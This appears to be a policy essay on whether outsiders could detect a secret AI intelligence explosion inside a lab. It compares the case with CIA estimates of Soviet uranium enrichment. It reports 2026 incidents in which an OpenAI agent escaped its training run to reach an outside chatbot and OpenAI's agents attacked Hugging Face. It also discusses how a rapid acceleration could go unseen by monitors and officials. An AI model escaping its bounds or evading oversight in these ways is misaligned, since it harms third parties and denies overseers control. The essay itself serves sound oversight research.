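OpenAI may have used few chips to develop its method for training reasoning models. It has not published the compute it used, but DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 had taken about 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000, on 512 chips. Developing the method first surely took OpenAI more. If it took a hundred times as many chip-hours, spread over six months, the work would still have occupied only about 3,400 chips, less than 2% of OpenAI's likely fleet in mid-2024.

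Demand did rise later, because a model that thinks for longer uses more inference for each answer. By then the product was public.

### What the successful estimate had

| Case | Resources used | Who could see them | What they concluded | Error | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 1943–45 | 269 MW on average in the peak month; silver; tens of thousands of workers | The utility, the Treasury, the workers | Mostly that it was war work | Few guessed the purpose | Spies, then the bombing of Hiroshima |
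| Soviet diffusion, 1958–61 | About 910 MW at one plant | CIA analysts, indirectly | 1,000 MW at that plant; 76 tonnes of uranium-235 in all | Power 10% too high, output perhaps 25% | Press reports, a censored photograph, the U-2 |
| Soviet centrifuges, 1957–69 | Probably a few megawatts at a known site | No known outsider | Significant production was unlikely | Missed an industrial plant | Soviet and Russian disclosures decades later |
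| DeepSeek, 2024–25 | 2,048 chips for one run; perhaps 50,000 in all | Chip suppliers, specialist analysts | Disputed estimates of its fleet | Still unknown | Its own reports and models |
| OpenAI's reasoning models, 2023–24 | Unknown, possibly a small share of its chips | Nobody outside, separately from other work | Nothing from resources | No estimate to check | Leaks, after a research paper |

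Reeves had three advantages: he knew that power use was proportional to output, the load at Verkh-Neyvinsk had few other explanations, and he could spend months on one question. When the Soviets brought in centrifuges, the CIA still had its analysts and its knowledge of the grid, but power use no longer tracked output, and the agency's estimates did not reflect the change. This suggests that a known link between input and output matters most. The DeepSeek case also supports this, because specialists were counting the company's chips but could not have derived the quality of its models from the count.

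Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and the table probably makes detection look easier than it is because programmes that stayed secret can't appear in it. Reeves also knew from other intelligence where the plants were and what they were for. He had to find out how much uranium they were making, not whether a secret programme existed. Outside signals about AI have worked best on similar questions of size, as when photographs exposed xAI's turbines and Oracle's accounts pointed to a very large customer.

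### Why AI is harder than uranium

Physics largely fixes how much separative work it takes to produce a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet programme needed about 211 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram, whichever machines it used. The electricity needed per SWU changes little until a new technology arrives. Switching from diffusion to centrifuges cut it by a factor of about 50, but the Soviets took decades to complete the switch.

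The compute needed for a given AI result keeps falling. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it improves by a factor of 50 in a little over three and a half years. If an internal acceleration raised that rate to tenfold a year, the same gain would take about 20 months. Even an analyst who had learned how much progress a lab got from each megawatt would have to measure it again within months, and the old figure would be furthest off when the lab was improving fastest.

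A diffusion plant also did only one job, so a change in its power use meant a change in enrichment. A data centre can switch from serving customers to running research agents with almost no change in power use. AI progress also has no standard unit like a kilogram of uranium-235, so two experts can disagree about how much progress a new model represents.

AI labs are also easier to watch because their employees talk to reporters, publish papers and move to rivals. The Soviet Union built its plants in closed cities and censored the workers' letters. In OpenAI's case, outsiders learned of the new method from employees' papers and leaks, not from the company's use of chips and power.

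## Whether a warning would come in time

The American analysts who missed the Soviet centrifuges had years to correct their mistake, because the Soviets took decades to replace their old plants. Officials watching an AI lab might have only months to notice a signal, work out what it means and act before the lab becomes independent.

### The case that outsiders would learn too late

The 2025 forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI progress inside a lab could accelerate very quickly without the public knowing. Most of the data centres would already exist, so nobody would see unusual construction when the acceleration began. Data centres that serve weak models to customers look much like those that run powerful research agents. If the acceleration lasts only a few months, it may be over before society can react.

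A large data centre still takes one to four years to build, and outsiders still can't tell from its power use whether it is running research agents or serving customers. It is much less certain whether a few months' warning would be enough.

The post's author also expects labs to have reasons to stay quiet. A lab might gain more from using its best models for research than from selling them. It might also worry that rivals would speed up if they knew, or that its own government would shut it down or take it over. The author still thinks a secret acceleration is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and accepts the main objections as reasonable.

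The best of those objections is probably that a project this large involves many people, and any of them might leak it. The author replies that AI systems would do much of the work, so fewer people would need to know. That may become true, but frontier labs still employ thousands of researchers, and news of OpenAI's reasoning models leaked ten months before their release.

A lab also needs customers and capital. Training may depend on feedback from customers, which would push the lab to release models close to its best. AI research needs less of this feedback because agents can test a change and see the result themselves, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The author thinks a lab could keep bringing in money by selling weaker models. Anthropic might not need to sell them for a while, given the cash it has raised.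 Foreign intelligence agencies might also discover the acceleration, but they would probably warn their own governments rather than the public.

One commenter doubted that progress would jump suddenly, and expected competition to reduce the value of a small lead because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. If only one or two labs could accelerate this suddenly, officials would at least know which ones to watch. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a lab and still look sudden from outside. If a lab releases a model every six months and its research triples in speed, customers would see 18 months' worth of progress at once.

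People might not believe an employee who raised the alarm. If someone claimed that AI was massively speeding up research, the author expected the public to dismiss the claim as more hype. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own.

So far the labs have been more open than feared in the post. Anthropic let METR examine its research and warned investors on 2 November that it might soon meet its threshold for accelerated progress. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday in November, according to company figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026). But the companies chose to release this information. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warn that substantial automation could happen without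 outsiders seeing it.

### How fast progress could become

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what might happen once AI can do all of a lab's research. They estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. For progress compressed into less than four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. These estimates all assume full automation, so they are not the overall odds of an acceleration.

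Three years of progress is a lot. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and about as long again to get from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The simulation's main assumptions are:

- AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, and the lab's compute stays fixed.
- Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
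- The return to research, which has to stay above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of recent AI progress before it reaches its limits, and improvements get harder to find along the way.
- Nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality.

With every parameter at its median, Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling in quality every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11 days. They credit software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress at the earlier rate, or 24 doublings. The simulated lab completes these in about ten months, making the first year and a half's progress in four. The pace rises for about three months and then starts to fall.

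Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Their figure for how far software is from its limits is largely guesswork. They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that a fixed stock of chips does not cap the pace of progress. If compute is the severe bottleneck that some sceptics expect, a lab could not make three years of progress in one year without more chips. But a real lab's compute would probably keep growing.

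Chan and colleagues also start from full automation, but without an initial jump. In their calculation, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each doubling raises the pace by about 31%, so the next takes 76% as long. The first three doublings take about ten and a half months and bring the pace to a little over twice today's. The next six take about seven months and bring it above ten times today's. Officials would therefore have most of their time early on, when the change would be hardest to see.

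This calculation leaves out bottlenecks in compute and data. It also averages the returns to research in three areas of AI, and in two of them the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down.

Forecasts of when full automation might arrive are also unsettled. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers an earlier milestone, when a lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Because an expert's forecast can move by more than a year in one quarter, officials can't safely rely on forecasts to decide when to prepare.

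### Three timelines

How much warning outsiders get depends largely on whether the lab needs anything from them. The delays in this table are rough estimates based on how long comparable steps have taken.

| | Existing chips only | Existing chips, then a purchase of more capacity | Chip design and production as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | More chips running research agents; better scores for unreleased models | A request for early delivery or short-term rentals | AI doing design work at chip companies, then orders for tools and factories |
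| Who holds it | The lab's staff and any evaluators working inside | Chip makers, cloud providers, lenders | Chip designers, toolmakers, factory owners and several governments |
| Delay before anyone outside understands it | About three months with inside access; otherwise until the next release or set of accounts, or longer | Up to a year for analysts; the supplier sees the order at once but not the reason | Probably months, because the suppliers take part in the work |
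| Time needed to act | Hours for the lab; months for officials | Days to hold back a delivery, if the contract or the law allows it | Months or years |
| Would the warning come in time? | Probably not, without inside access | Perhaps in time to limit the new capacity | Probably, for the hardware |

Suppose the hypothetical lab moved its 20,000 chips on 1 June. An evaluator working inside the lab might see the move that week. If a study of the move's effects began on 15 June and took 11 weeks, as METR's study at Anthropic did, the evaluator would have an answer by the end of August. Without an evaluator, outsiders might have to wait for the July to September accounts, which a listed company could file as late as mid-November. Those accounts might not separate spending on research agents from spending on training.

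By mid-November, a lab working at twice its old pace would have made 11 months of progress since June, and a lab on Davidson and Houlden's median path would have made about two years.

The change could also be abrupt. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If the agents no longer had to wait, the same sessions could finish up to five times as fast. The lab would need more computing power at any moment, but it could take this from other work without a supplier's approval.

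If the lab also wants more capacity, its suppliers will hear from it quickly. The chip maker in the example would get a request for early delivery in July and would have to guess the reason. Holding back the delivery could still help, especially if a shortage of chips was limiting the lab's research, but it would not slow the agents already running.

An acceleration that reached chip design and production would involve companies in several countries, and their engineers would see AI taking over parts of the work. This stage would leave the most time to respond because factories take years to build, but it would probably also begin last. By the time a maker of chipmaking equipment noticed, the lab might have had a year or more of fast progress in software.

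### How much one signal should count

A signal is strong evidence only if it is much more common in labs that are accelerating than in labs that aren't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an official collects 2,000 annual reports from labs, and 5% of them, or 100, come from labs that are accelerating internally.

Compute doubled in 90% of the accelerating labs, but also in 70% of the others, because the whole industry is growing. The official would therefore see a doubling in 90 reports from accelerating labs and 1,330 from ordinary ones. Only 90 of these 1,420 reports, about 6%, would come from accelerating labs, so a doubling would barely raise the official's initial estimate of a 5% chance that a lab is accelerating.

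Now suppose the official looks for a jump in internal inference while sales stay flat, and this pattern appears in 60% of the accelerating labs and 5% of the others. That produces 60 true reports and 95 false ones, so the probability that a reported lab is accelerating rises to 60/155, or about 39%.

| Observation | In accelerating labs | In other labs | Probability if observed | Probability if not observed |
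|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doubled in a year | 90% | 70% | 6% | 2% |
| Internal inference jumped while sales stayed flat | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2% |

The 39% depends heavily on how rare the pattern is in ordinary labs. If 15% of them showed it, perhaps because several had a bad year for sales, the probability would be only 17%. The 39% also depends on how likely officials thought acceleration was before they saw the pattern. If they already thought it was 20% likely at a particular lab, seeing the pattern there would raise the probability to 75%.

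Even simple sales figures can be misleading. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, growth in their combined revenue speeds up even if neither company is growing any faster.

The probabilities matter because some responses do much more harm than others if the alarm is false. At 6%, acting makes sense only if the benefit of being right is at least 15 times the harm from a false alarm, compared with 1.6 times at 39%. Asking a lab for its records might be worthwhile at 6%, but stopping its research would be hard to justify.

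Unfortunately, outsiders can see only the weak signal. The forum post describes a hypothetical case in which someone notices that a lab has far more inference capacity than its public models need. But the post acknowledges that this person would have to know how much those models are used and how much computing each use takes.

### Who could act, and how fast

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of response times. OpenAI published a minute-by-minute account of one in September, which Pistillo and colleagues relay. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, except for METR's investigation, which METR's *Featured Research* dates to 26 August.

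| What happened | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, 20 September | An automatic monitor flagged it | 15 minutes |
| | A person began to review it | 3 minutes after the flag |
| | OpenAI stopped the run | 2.5 hours later |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 3 days after it ended |
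| | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible | 7 days after it ended |
| | METR published an independent investigation | 44 days after it ended |
| METR began its study of Anthropic's research, 12 August | METR published its findings | 12 weeks |
| President Trump named the head of the Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | The task force's recommendations are due | 120 days |

A lab can stop a run within hours, an outside investigation takes weeks, and a government may need months just to decide what its powers should be. The fast responses also depended on an alarm that went off when an agent broke a rule, and self-improvement might accelerate without any agent breaking one.

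An emergency could also overwhelm the people who review alarms. Each week, Anthropic's staff review about 50 records that its monitors have flagged, almost always within a week of the event. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewing them would take almost two years. The company could presumably move faster in a crisis, but nobody knows by how much.

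Few outsiders could stop a lab quickly. A cloud provider could switch off a lab's rented machines, but it would risk a lawsuit unless its contract or an official order allowed this. Investors could withhold new money, but this would have little effect on a lab with enough cash for two years.

American officials may lack clear power to give such an order. Ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency authority. The FRONTIER Act would do the same for the Secretary of Commerce. Both were still proposals when Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November. Officials might try to use older emergency laws, but a lab could challenge that use in court.

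### When seeing is not enough

A signal restrains a lab only if it reaches someone who understands it and has both the will and the power to act. In November 2026 METR understood the signal well enough to publish good evidence that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but it had no authority over the company and depended on it for access. Pistillo and colleagues note that during the study, METR and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety.

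California officials who read a lab's risk summaries can't order the lab to slow down, and a chip maker that delays a shipment may lose the customer.

Investors may even be paying for the acceleration. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded by Richard Socher, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Another company, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI. Google is backing it and supplying computing power. Backers of both companies already know that the goal is for the AI to improve itself, and a sign of success would give them a reason to invest more.

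A warning can fail at any step in this chain, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose an accelerating lab has a 60% chance of producing a clear signal, whoever sees it has a 50% chance of understanding it in time, that person has a 30% chance of being willing to report it, and an official then has a 50% chance of being able to act before it is too late. The chance that all four happen is 4.5%. Raising the chance of a clear signal to 90% with a better detector would increase the total to only 6.8%. Raising willingness to report to 90%, for instance with a legal duty to report and protection for those who comply, would increase it to 13.5%.

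Officials can also save time by deciding in advance how to respond. Chan and colleagues argue that normal policymaking would be too slow during a rapid acceleration. They suggest writing emergency plans and arranging with data centre operators for a way to pause specific research workloads.

If officials learned of a possible acceleration, waited 11 weeks for a study and then took 120 days to decide on a response, 28 weeks would pass. On Davidson and Houlden's median path, the lab would make 2.3 years' progress in that time. If the lab instead reported its compute use every two weeks and had one week to explain a sudden jump, with a pause already agreed in case it couldn't, officials could act within three weeks, before the lab had made three months' progress. At twice the normal pace, which is closer to what METR found at Anthropic, the lab would make 13 months' progress during the slower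 response and six weeks' progress during the faster one.

Chan and colleagues warn that if a ready-made power to pause research is badly designed, a government could use it to slow every company except a favourite. False alarms would also delay useful work, and with the illustrative numbers, 61% of the alarms from even the better signal would be false. An official could limit both problems by first demanding the lab's records, and then pausing only the addition of new research agents while an independent evaluator checked the lab's explanation.
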